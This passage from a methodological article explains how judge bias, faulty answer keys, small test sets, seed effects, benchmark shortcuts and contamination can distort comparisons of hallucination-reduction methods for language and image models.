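| The 200 human grades alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Correction formula | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The uncorrected rates are 2.0 and 7.6 points too high on average, even though they look the most precise. For model B, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than the human grades alone. Most of B's uncertainty comes from the estimate of $f$, so having humans grade more sound answers would reduce it most.

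PPI++, a newer method that Fiedler also tested, starts from the human grades and uses the judge to adjust them:

$$h = h_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(j_{\text{all}} - j_{\text{human}})$$

Here $h_{\text{human}}$ is the hallucination rate in the human-graded sample based on the human grades, $j_{\text{human}}$ is the rate in the same sample based on the judge's grades, and $j_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate on the other 1,000 answers. If the judge flags a larger share of answers in the small sample than in the large one, the small sample probably contains unusually many hallucinations, so the method lowers the estimate. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the strength of this adjustment, to minimize the standard error. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable when the judge's error rates differed between models, but the correction formula with shared error rates did not.

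Even with PPI++, the 95% margin of error for the gap between A and B in this example is about 5.6 points. Two hundred human grades per model are therefore enough to detect a large grading bias but too few to confirm a four-point improvement. Having people grade both models' answers to the same questions would narrow the margin somewhat.

### Wrong answers in POPE's key

A benchmark with a fixed answer key needs no judge model, but the key can be wrong. POPE's answers come from MSCOCO, a photo collection in which annotators marked 80 types of object. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models scored between 86% and 88% on POPE even when the models improved elsewhere. The researchers reviewed 100 answers marked wrong under POPE's key and found the key incorrect or disputable in as many as 20. Some cases depended on definitions, such as whether a truck counts as a car.

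This review could not find questions on which the model's answer and the key had the same error. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3% had a wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those with the answer "no". Typical errors included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and people in the background that the original annotators had missed. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already revised POPE to correct errors such as a plate labelled as a bowl.

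Most of the errors are false "yes" labels, so the original answer key favours models that often answer "yes". Each of POPE's three question sets has 3,000 questions, of which 1,500 are labelled "yes". About 140 of those labels are wrong, so a model that correctly answers "no" to all 140 questions loses 4.7 points of accuracy.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions, and then scored 17 models against both keys. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three sets. F1 combines precision and recall for the "yes" answers.

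| Model | Answered "yes" on POPE | F1 and rank, original key | F1 and rank, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |

This matters for alignment methods because training against hallucination can make a model more reluctant to say that an object is present, and the original key marks some correct "no" answers as wrong. These errors may explain part of the drop in POPE score, from 86.4 to 84.4, after training on RLHF-V. Retesting those models on the corrected labels would settle this.

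Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for deciding which parts of an image a model should examine. When its system answered after a single look at the image, POPE marked 234 of the answers as wrong. The corrected key made 137 of them right and removed 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. About three quarters of the apparent errors therefore came from faulty or unclear labels. The system had accepted these answers without a closer look, so the questions were probably easier than average.

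The corrected labels are public, so researchers can regrade saved POPE answers without running the models again.

### A judge without the picture

In the original MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers about images without seeing them. It receives a reference answer and a short list of objects in the picture, so a correct detail that appears in neither can look like a hallucination. When Amirloo and colleagues compared two models' results by hand, they disagreed with the judge on 21 of the 96 questions. The judge had flagged correct answers and missed real hallucinations.

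The table below compares this judge with MMHalBench-V's judge, which sees the image. The scores are for LLaVA 1.6-7B after three kinds of training based on the POVID dataset. Online DPO trains on fresh answers from the policy, ranked by a larger model, and mixed DPO adds the fixed pairs.

| Training | Judge without image | Judge with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| DPO | 3.16 | 3.07 |
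| Online DPO | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Mixed DPO | 2.83 | 3.10 |

Online and mixed DPO appear to make the model worse when the judge can't see the image, but appear to improve it when the judge can. MMHalBench-V also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the judge, so access to the image may not be the only reason the results reversed. Still, a paper that used only the original judge would have reported that mixed DPO increases hallucination.

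### Grading by word overlap

Some evaluations replace the judge with a measure of word overlap such as ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-L score is $2L/(m+n)$, where $n$ is the number of words in the answer, $m$ is the number in the reference, and $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. A common rule is to count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

This rule penalizes length. If the reference answer is "Cyril Ramaphosa", a correct 11-word answer that contains the name scores 0.31 and passes, but a 12-word one scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. An alignment method that makes answers longer will raise the false-alarm rate even if it adds no false statements. The rule also passes some wrong answers, such as the invented name "Jacob Ramaphosa", which scores 0.5.

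*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this ROUGE rule and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human grades of 200 answers from a Mistral model. Both caught 95.7% of the hallucinations that people had identified, but people agreed with only 40.1% of the answers ROUGE flagged, compared with 73.6% of those the judge flagged. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary answers.

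The study concerns programs that detect hallucinations, not alignment methods, but it shows how much the choice of grading can change a result. One detector flags answers in which the model gave its own words a low probability. On one dataset, it scored 0.85 with ROUGE grades and 0.58 with the judge's grades, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score, but the drop is 31% relative to the higher one. A researcher comparing alignment methods should likewise check whether the methods rank in the same order under a different grading method.

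### A four-point gap on 300 questions

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. Suppose model A hallucinates on 60 of 300 questions and model B on 48, or 20% and 16%. If a researcher treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{300} + \frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{300}} = 0.031$$

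The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the four-point gap, from about −2 to +10 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small advantage for A to a large one for B.

But both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, and a question on which both models hallucinate adds nothing to the gap. Suppose 30 questions produced a hallucination only from A, 18 only from B, and 30 from both. A paired analysis uses the difference on each question, which is 1, −1 or 0. Its standard error is

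$$\sqrt{\frac{(30+18)/300 - 0.04^2}{300}} = 0.023$$

The interval narrows to about −0.5 to +8.5 points but still includes zero, so the result is suggestive at best. Flipping a fair coin for each of the 48 questions where the models differ would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, because it usually reduces the uncertainty without requiring more data. He also advises researchers to publish the number of questions, the standard error of each score, and the interval for each difference. Paired analysis requires each model's grade on every question, so a reader cannot do it from two published averages.

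### How large a gap each benchmark can detect

The next table gives the 95% margin of error for the gap between two models that disagree on 16% of the items, as A and B do. The margins are smaller for models that disagree less often. For MMHal-Bench, the margin applies to the share of hallucinated answers, not the average rating.

| Benchmark | Test items | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
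| MMHal-Bench | 96 | 8.0 |
| MHumanEval | 146 | 6.5 |
| Object HalBench | 300 | 4.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 2.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| AMBER (image descriptions) | 1,004 | 2.5 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.2 |

A true gap equal to the margin would reach significance only about half the time. Under the same assumption, a researcher needs almost 800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gap. Several of the image benchmarks are far smaller, and the blind ranking from the label swap was smaller still, with 70 summaries.

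In the published ranking on Object HalBench, only a few answers can separate two methods. Yu, Xu and colleagues report a 2.4-point lead over RLAIF-V, which comes from 37 hallucinated descriptions against 44. This difference would be significant in a paired test only if the two models disagreed on nine descriptions or fewer, and separately trained models probably disagree on many more. By contrast, the 10.6-point gap the same researchers found between reference answers and the model's own answers is significant even without pairing.

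### Related questions and repeated answers

These margins are valid only if the items are independent. POPE has six questions about each image, and a model that misreads a dark or crowded photograph may get several wrong. If a benchmark has $k$ questions per image and the correlation between their score differences is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$. With six questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, so 3,000 questions give the same precision as 1,500 independent ones.

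Combining POPE's three sets adds less information than it seems to. They use the same 500 images and the same 1,500 "yes" questions, so their 9,000 rows contain at most 6,000 different questions.

Miller calculated the effect on real benchmarks using clustered standard errors. On DROP, which asks several questions about each text passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

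Scores based on single claims can also rest on less data than the number of claims suggests. A hundred biographies with 30 claims each yield 3,000 claims, but a model that knows little about a person will make many errors in that person's biography. If the correlation between errors in the same biography is only 0.1, the 3,000 claims carry as much information as about 770 independent ones. The researcher should therefore treat each biography as one unit.

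Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same questions can give a different score. Miller suggests collecting several answers to each question and averaging their grades. In his example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance (the square of the standard error) with $K$ answers per question is $(1+2/K)/3$ times the variance with one answer. Two answers reduce it by a third and four by half. Adding more answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The researcher must average the grades within each question before computing the standard error, since four answers to each of 300 questions are not equivalent to one answer to each of 1,200 questions.

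Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose the most probable next word every time, which removes this randomness. Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it changes what the benchmark measures. For example, if a model answers a question in one word and is wrong in 40% of ordinary attempts, it will always give the true answer at temperature zero, and the benchmark will miss a hallucination that many users would see.

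Mistakes in these calculations seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing (2026), which found that standard errors from typical evaluation procedures are 40% to 60% too small. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now makes the correct analysis easier by computing paired and clustered comparisons from the output of common evaluation tools.

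### New questions are not new training runs

A confidence interval over questions shows how much the gap between two trained models might change with other questions of the same kind, but not how much it might change if the researcher trained both models again. A claim about an alignment method requires evidence about both kinds of variation, because anyone who uses the method will train a new model.

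Suppose two methods are equally good, but each method's hallucination rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gap between single runs of the two methods then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. On a benchmark of 20,000 questions, a paired test with the 16% disagreement rate would find a significant gap in about four out of five such comparisons. The trained models do differ in these cases, but because of their seeds rather than the methods.

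The same variation widens the interval in the 300-question example. With one run per method, the paired interval of −0.5 to +8.5 becomes about −2 to +10. Averaging five runs per method narrows it to about −1 to +9. Most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the questions, so adding questions would help more than adding runs.

In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral 7B model, first with SFT and then with GRPO, to turn building regulations into outlines of Python programs. They counted any class or function that was not in the reference outline as a hallucination. The average number of hallucinations per outline fell from 21.6 after SFT to 18.6 after GRPO.

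Shi and colleagues tested this difference on 68 regulations and found it significant (p = 0.011 on a paired t-test and p < 0.001 on a rank-based test). They averaged their main accuracy measures over three training seeds, but for the hallucination count they used a single training run, with results averaged over six SFT starting points. The p-values therefore support the claim that these trained models invent fewer functions on similar regulations, but they do not show how reliably GRPO would produce the same reduction with new seeds.

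The regulations are not fully independent, since some samples share a text or a reference outline. The median fell only from 15 to 14, so a few outlines with very long lists of invented functions probably account for much of the three-point drop in the average.

An inexpensive check is to train the baseline twice with different seeds and compare the two results as if they came from different methods. If the two baseline runs differ as much as the baseline and the new method do, the comparison provides little evidence for the new method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a related control, running two sets of answers from one model through the whole comparison.

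### Different seeds, identical runs

Changing the seed does not guarantee that a run will differ. In the OXRL study, Li trained DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds and got exactly 51.18% on the GSM8K math problems each time. The component of the PyTorch library that sets the order of the training examples uses seed 0 unless the program specifies another, and Li's program didn't. All three runs therefore used the same examples in the same order and produced the same model.

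After fixing the fault, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds.

| Method | Before the fix | New runs | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

The old scores for DPO and SimPO are higher than any of the new ones. DPO led SimPO by 7.7 points before the fix and 10.4 points after it. The order of the methods did not change, but a smaller lead could easily have disappeared. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

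The fault may also have affected the comparison of 20 DPO variants with five seeds each. Li reports that 12 variants ended with identical training losses for all five seeds and attributes this to the same component. But every variant's accuracy differs between seeds in the results, which is hard to reconcile with identical training. It is unclear how many of the 100 runs were independent.

This kind of fault is easy to miss because the results look unusually stable. A researcher can detect it by checking whether runs with different seeds have different training losses after a few steps. A reader should be suspicious of a standard deviation of exactly zero, as in Li's results for several methods at 7 billion parameters.

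### Correcting for many comparisons

Li compared 19 variants with DPO. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If all 19 variants were as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The tests share the same DPO runs, so they are not fully independent, but the risk is still high.

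Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a variant needed a p-value below $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. ORPO (p = 0.013) and DPOP (p = 0.019) had the largest leads over DPO, but neither met this threshold, though either result would have counted as significant in a single test planned in advance.

The correction makes real differences harder to detect. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one point, but this seems far too optimistic. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If a variant's scores vary as much, a true gap would have to be about 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, compared with between 4 and 5 points without the correction.

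Papers on hallucination often make many comparisons without counting them. Testing a new method against five baselines on four benchmarks makes 20 comparisons, and each additional metric adds more. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered analysis to any number of models. Its example compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, which already gives 15 pairs.

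Researchers can avoid much of this loss of sensitivity by choosing one main comparison before they see the results, such as the new method against tuned DPO on one benchmark. That comparison can use the ordinary threshold, and they can report the rest as exploratory. If all comparisons matter equally, Holm's method is better than Bonferroni's because it gives the same protection against false findings and never detects fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

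## Whether a gap carries over to other benchmarks, models and uses

A fair comparison on one benchmark with one starting model shows which method did better under those conditions. Most readers also want to know whether the method reduces hallucinations on other tests, in larger or newer models, or in answers to ordinary users, but even a real gap may not carry over to any of these.

### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

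A model can score higher on some multiple-choice benchmarks without being more truthful. One TruthfulQA question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

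TruthfulQA's developers responded with a new version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer per question, similar in format and length where possible. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they argue that past results are probably valid because models performed similarly on the old version, and nearly all did better on the new one. The higher scores are weak evidence, because guessing is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with the original five or six.

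The new version has shortcuts too. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer by six features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. A simple classifier used these features to separate true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, without seeing the questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, with 83% accuracy.

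Negation is the strongest of the six cues. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A model that always picks the answer that opens with a negation, and guesses when both or neither do, would be right $50 + (25-6)/2 = 59.5\%$ of the time.

This could distort a comparison of alignment methods. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70%. If preference training teaches it to favour "No" when unsure, its score rises to about 75.7%. A paper would then report a gain of 5.7 points, although the model had learned nothing about the questions.

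Chandak and colleagues point out that a model may not rely on patterns in the options when it can also see the question. To test how much these shortcuts matter, Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs until their classifier did little better than chance, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. They then ranked 14 open models on the full and reduced sets. The rank correlation was 0.827, so about 83 of the 91 pairs of models stayed in the same order.

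The shortcuts therefore explain little of how those 14 models rank. But two methods applied to the same starting model will usually score closer together than 14 different models do, and small gaps are the most likely to reverse. Researchers who report a small gain on TruthfulQA should check whether the gain remains on the cleaned set.

Training on such pairs carries a greater risk. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the features typical of true ones. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% right, far worse than guessing, so it had learned to rely on those features. When trained on the cleaned set, it got 45.0% right. An alignment method trained on similar pairs could learn to rely on the same features.

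Cleaning a dataset removes only the shortcuts that researchers look for. GoldenSwag is a version of the common-sense test HellaSwag that its developers designed to have fewer such flaws. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the answer options alone still scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

### Answer length in HaluEval

The question-answering part of HaluEval has an even stronger shortcut. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its correct ones. The six-feature classifier scored an AUC of 0.973 here, meaning it rated a random hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one 97.3% of the time.

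*The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer in a Mistral model's ordinary output as well as in HaluEval. But detecting hallucinations by answer length alone on three question sets gave an average AUC of 0.67 for a Llama model and 0.69 for the Mistral model. HaluEval thus exaggerates a real but much weaker tendency. An alignment method that makes a model more likely to label long answers as hallucinated could improve its HaluEval score, yet lead it to reject correct long answers elsewhere.

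A benchmark that reuses another's examples can also have its problems. Namjoo and colleagues report that HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, so a method that improves both scores has not passed two independent tests.

Benchmarks that ask for a written answer, such as SimpleQA, keep models from using shortcuts in the answer options. Chandak and colleagues recommend converting existing multiple-choice questions to this format. The model answers without seeing the options, and a second model checks whether its answer matches the reference. Several models changed rank when the researchers graded them this way, so the shortcuts affect comparisons as well as absolute scores.

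### Agreement between benchmarks

Two benchmarks without shortcuts can still rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared 20 models on a newly generated hallucination test and three older ones. It reports Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Older test | Kendall's τ with the new test | Pairs in the same order (if no ties) |
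|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.695 | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 0.653 | 83% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.289 | 64% |

SimpleQA, TriviaQA and the new test measure how well a model recalls facts, while TruthfulQA measures whether it repeats popular misconceptions. With only 20 models, the agreement with TruthfulQA is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.079). A method that raises TruthfulQA scores may therefore do little to improve factual recall.

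Benchmarks also define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* counts a statement as hallucinated if it conflicts with the prompt or with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This answer is now wrong, but it is not a hallucination by that definition. SimpleQA would mark a similar error as incorrect. A method that teaches a model newer facts could thus improve its SimpleQA score and leave its *HalluLens* score unchanged.

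Two benchmarks whose scores correlate strongly across different models may still rank two alignment methods differently. Large models know more than small ones, so they tend to do better on every factual benchmark, which raises the correlation. Two policies trained from the same starting model have nearly the same knowledge, so their ranking depends more on caution, length and style, which each benchmark treats differently. For one starting model, the ranking of three preference datasets reversed between POPE and MMHalBench-V.

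The ranking can even change between two forms of the same benchmark. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, which introduced F-DPO, tested several versions of Qwen2.5-14B on the same 500 TruthfulQA questions. The table shows each version's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one correct option, and the word overlap between its written answers and the reference answers.

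| Training | Multiple choice | Written answers (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0.315 |
| SFT | 37.1% | 0.363 |
| SFT on factual answers | 39.3% | 0.383 |
| Standard DPO | 47.2% | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 58.5% | 0.306 |

The multiple-choice and written-answer rankings are exact opposites, apart from the order of the two SFT versions. The paper suggests that F-DPO scores low on written answers because its answers are more cautious and concise. That is plausible, since word overlap is a poor measure of truth, but models can also use known shortcuts to score well on multiple choice. Having people or an independent judge grade the written answers would show which ranking to trust.

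### Training data that overlaps with the test

A method can also score better on a benchmark because its training data contains some of the test questions. Suppose a baseline hallucinates on 30% of 1,000 questions, including 30 of the 100 that also appear in the new method's preference data. If the new method answers those 100 correctly and matches the baseline on the rest, its hallucination rate is 27%. This three-point gap would not appear on new questions.

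If a benchmark overlaps with the starting model's earlier training data, the overlap affects both methods, so it is less likely to favour one of them. But it can still hide a difference because neither method can improve on questions the model has already memorized. *HalluLens* concludes that TruthfulQA is saturated because training data now includes it, and cites earlier work that found it likely to be contaminated. TruthfulQA's developers add that companies may target it, or similar questions, when they develop their training. A model can then become specialized in such questions even if its training data contains none of the originals.

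*HalluLens* tries to prevent this by generating new questions for each evaluation. Both methods should answer the same set, because otherwise part of the gap may come from one set being harder.

For image models, the overlap often involves COCO (also called MSCOCO), the photo collection behind POPE and CHAIR. Several preference datasets use its photographs too. There are two ways this can affect a comparison:

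- **The same photographs.** If a photograph appears in both the preference data and the benchmark, the model may remember which objects it contains. Researchers can look for duplicates, remove them from the test and calculate the scores again.
- **The same kind of photographs.** Even when no photograph appears in both, the model has practised on the same everyday scenes and the same 80 object types. Removing duplicates doesn't help here. The researchers have to test the model on photographs from another source, preferably with objects outside those 80 types.

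The POVID dataset illustrates the second problem. Its preferred answers are based on LLaVA data, much of which describes COCO photographs. Of the three datasets Amirloo and colleagues compared, only POVID raised the POPE score. Training on COCO scenes may have contributed, but the datasets differ in so many ways that the result is not evidence of contamination. Repeating the comparison on other photographs would show whether POVID's advantage depends on COCO.

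Training on material similar to the benchmark's is legitimate, and it may be just what a developer wants if users will upload everyday photographs. But it is a mistake to present the result as a general reduction in hallucination, because it might not hold for medical scans or diagrams.

### One starting model or several

Many papers on image models test a new method mainly on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Their results may not hold for a larger or newer model, which has learned more and makes different mistakes. Training on preference pairs that correct the small model's errors may improve the larger one only slightly. The larger model may also hallucinate less before training, which leaves less room for improvement, and it may need different training settings. In the OXRL study, the ranking of training methods on math problems changed with model size.

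A finding about models can become outdated within a few years. *TruthfulQA* (2021) found that the largest models of the time were generally less truthful than smaller ones. One explanation was that they had learned to imitate popular misconceptions more accurately. By early 2025, the benchmark's developers reported that the highest-scoring models were often the most capable, and that even models without alignment training seemed to improve with size.

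The F-DPO paper is more informative than most because it repeats the comparison on seven models. The table shows how many percentage points lower the hallucination rate was with F-DPO than with standard DPO. A negative number means F-DPO did worse.

| Model | Lead on the paper's own test | Relative reduction on that test | Lead on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 72% | −1.0 |
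| Qwen2-7B | 15.6 | 66% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.6 | 47% | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 25% | 6.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4 | 26% | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 | 18% | 1.7 |

On the paper's own test, the lead varied ninefold. Within each family, larger models had larger relative reductions. The family seems to matter too, since F-DPO reduced hallucinations by 72% for Qwen3-8B but by only 26% for Gemma-2-9B, which is about the same size.

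Random variation between training runs probably does not explain these differences. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with three seeds, the average rate was 41.3% for DPO and 29.2% for F-DPO, with standard errors below one point. Other models may vary more between seeds, but the difference between a 2-point lead and a 22-point lead would still be hard to attribute to chance.

The average lead on the paper's own test is 10.5 points. If the seven models were a random sample from a larger group with normally distributed leads, the 95% confidence interval for that group's average would run from about 4 to 17 points. A developer who plans to train one other model needs a prediction interval, which also accounts for the variation between models and runs from about −8 to +29 points. The results therefore support the claim that F-DPO helps on average under these test conditions, but they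 do not predict its benefit for an eighth model with any precision.

Even this estimate applies only to similar models. The seven models have 14 billion parameters or fewer and come from three families, so they provide little evidence about frontier models. A researcher who can do only a few extra runs will probably learn most from adding a second family and one clearly larger model.

### Hard questions and ordinary requests

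Benchmark designers often choose difficult questions because easy ones don't separate good models from better ones. The trainers who wrote SimpleQA filtered out easy questions. For KGHaluBench, Robertson and colleagues favored less common types of subject, such as paintings, and removed trivial facts, such as a person's given name. A 40% hallucination rate on such questions therefore doesn't mean that a model hallucinates in 40% of its everyday answers.

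If a share $p$ of users' requests resemble the benchmark questions, the rate in use is

$$p \times \text{rate on hard requests} + (1-p) \times \text{rate on ordinary requests}$$

Suppose method A hallucinates on 40% of hard requests and 2% of ordinary ones, and method B on 30% and 2.5%. Method B leads by ten points on a benchmark made up only of hard requests. If 5% of users' requests are hard, both methods hallucinate in about 3.9% of answers. If only 2% are hard, A has the lower rate, at 2.8% against 3.1%.

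F-DPO's lead over DPO, averaged over the seven models, shrank from 10.5 percentage points on the paper's own test to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's general instructions are closer to ordinary use than a test built around hallucinated answers, though they are not a sample of real traffic. Much of the drop occurred because hallucination rates were lower overall on AlpacaEval, where DPO models hallucinated in 4.5% of answers, compared with 22.1% on the first test. F-DPO's reduction relative to DPO's rate fell less, from 47% to 31%, but more than half of the 1.4-point lead came from Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model.

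Choosing hard questions can also create a false gap if researchers use the baseline to choose them. Suppose a baseline model gets each of 200 questions right half the time. A researcher who keeps only the questions it got wrong will have about 100. On a second attempt, the same model would get about 50 of them right, and so would a new method that changed nothing. Researchers can avoid this false gap by running both models again on the selected questions instead of reusing the baseline answers that determined the selection.

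The most direct way to estimate the effect in use is to sample real requests, remove personal details, and have both models answer them with the same tools and instructions as in the product. Hallucinations may be rare in such a sample, so it has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hallucination rate from 3% to 2%, a researcher needs about 3,100 requests if exactly one of the two models hallucinates on 4% of them. Many requests, such as those for a poem, don't call for factual claims, so it also helps to report the rate among answers that make them.

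Difficult questions remain useful because rare errors can be serious. A wrong drug dose matters more than many small mistakes about film release dates. A developer can test high-risk topics such as drug dosing separately and report their error rates alongside the overall rate.

### What released models can show

When companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release a model, they publish a system card, a document that describes its tests and risks. The card may compare the new model's hallucination rate with an earlier model's. The two models may differ in reasoning time, access to search and much else besides the training method the company has described, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the method caused an improvement.

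Independent tests of released models have the same limitation. The gap in abstention between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on KGHaluBench may come from differences in size, training or both, and the benchmark results don't show which. If one of two models can search the web, even a large gap between them is weak evidence of how either would answer from memory.

A company could provide better evidence by training a second version of the new model without the method and publishing both results. This may be too expensive for a large model, but the same comparison on a smaller model trained with the same procedure would at least show whether the method helps the smaller model.

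A buyer can reasonably choose not to control for differences in size, data and tools, since these are part of what they are paying for. They should still compare the models on their own kind of request, with the settings and tools they will use, and repeat the comparison when the company updates the model.

### Effects on helpfulness and other skills

A method that reduces hallucinations may make a model worse in other ways, and the measured side effects also depend on the test. On the F-DPO paper's own test set, GPT-4o-mini rated all seven models as more helpful after F-DPO. The average rating for Qwen3-8B rose from 4.8 to 7.1 out of 10. On AlpacaEval, its rating fell from 8.2 to 8.0, and the share of answers rated inadequate rose from 4% to 6%.

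The paper describes this as a trade-off between helpfulness and factuality because Qwen3-8B also had the largest drop in hallucinations, but that drop occurred on the paper's own test. On AlpacaEval, the model became slightly less helpful and slightly less accurate on the same prompts. Researchers need to measure both qualities on the same answers to tell whether a gain in one came with a loss in the other.

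Average helpfulness can also hide losses in narrower skills. *HalluLens* notes that models can lose abilities during RLHF, an effect known as the alignment tax. InstructGPT's training added pretraining text to limit this effect. A comparison should therefore test skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions on the same checkpoints that produced the hallucination scores. Otherwise researchers could report one checkpoint with few hallucinations and another with good general ability, when no single model has both.
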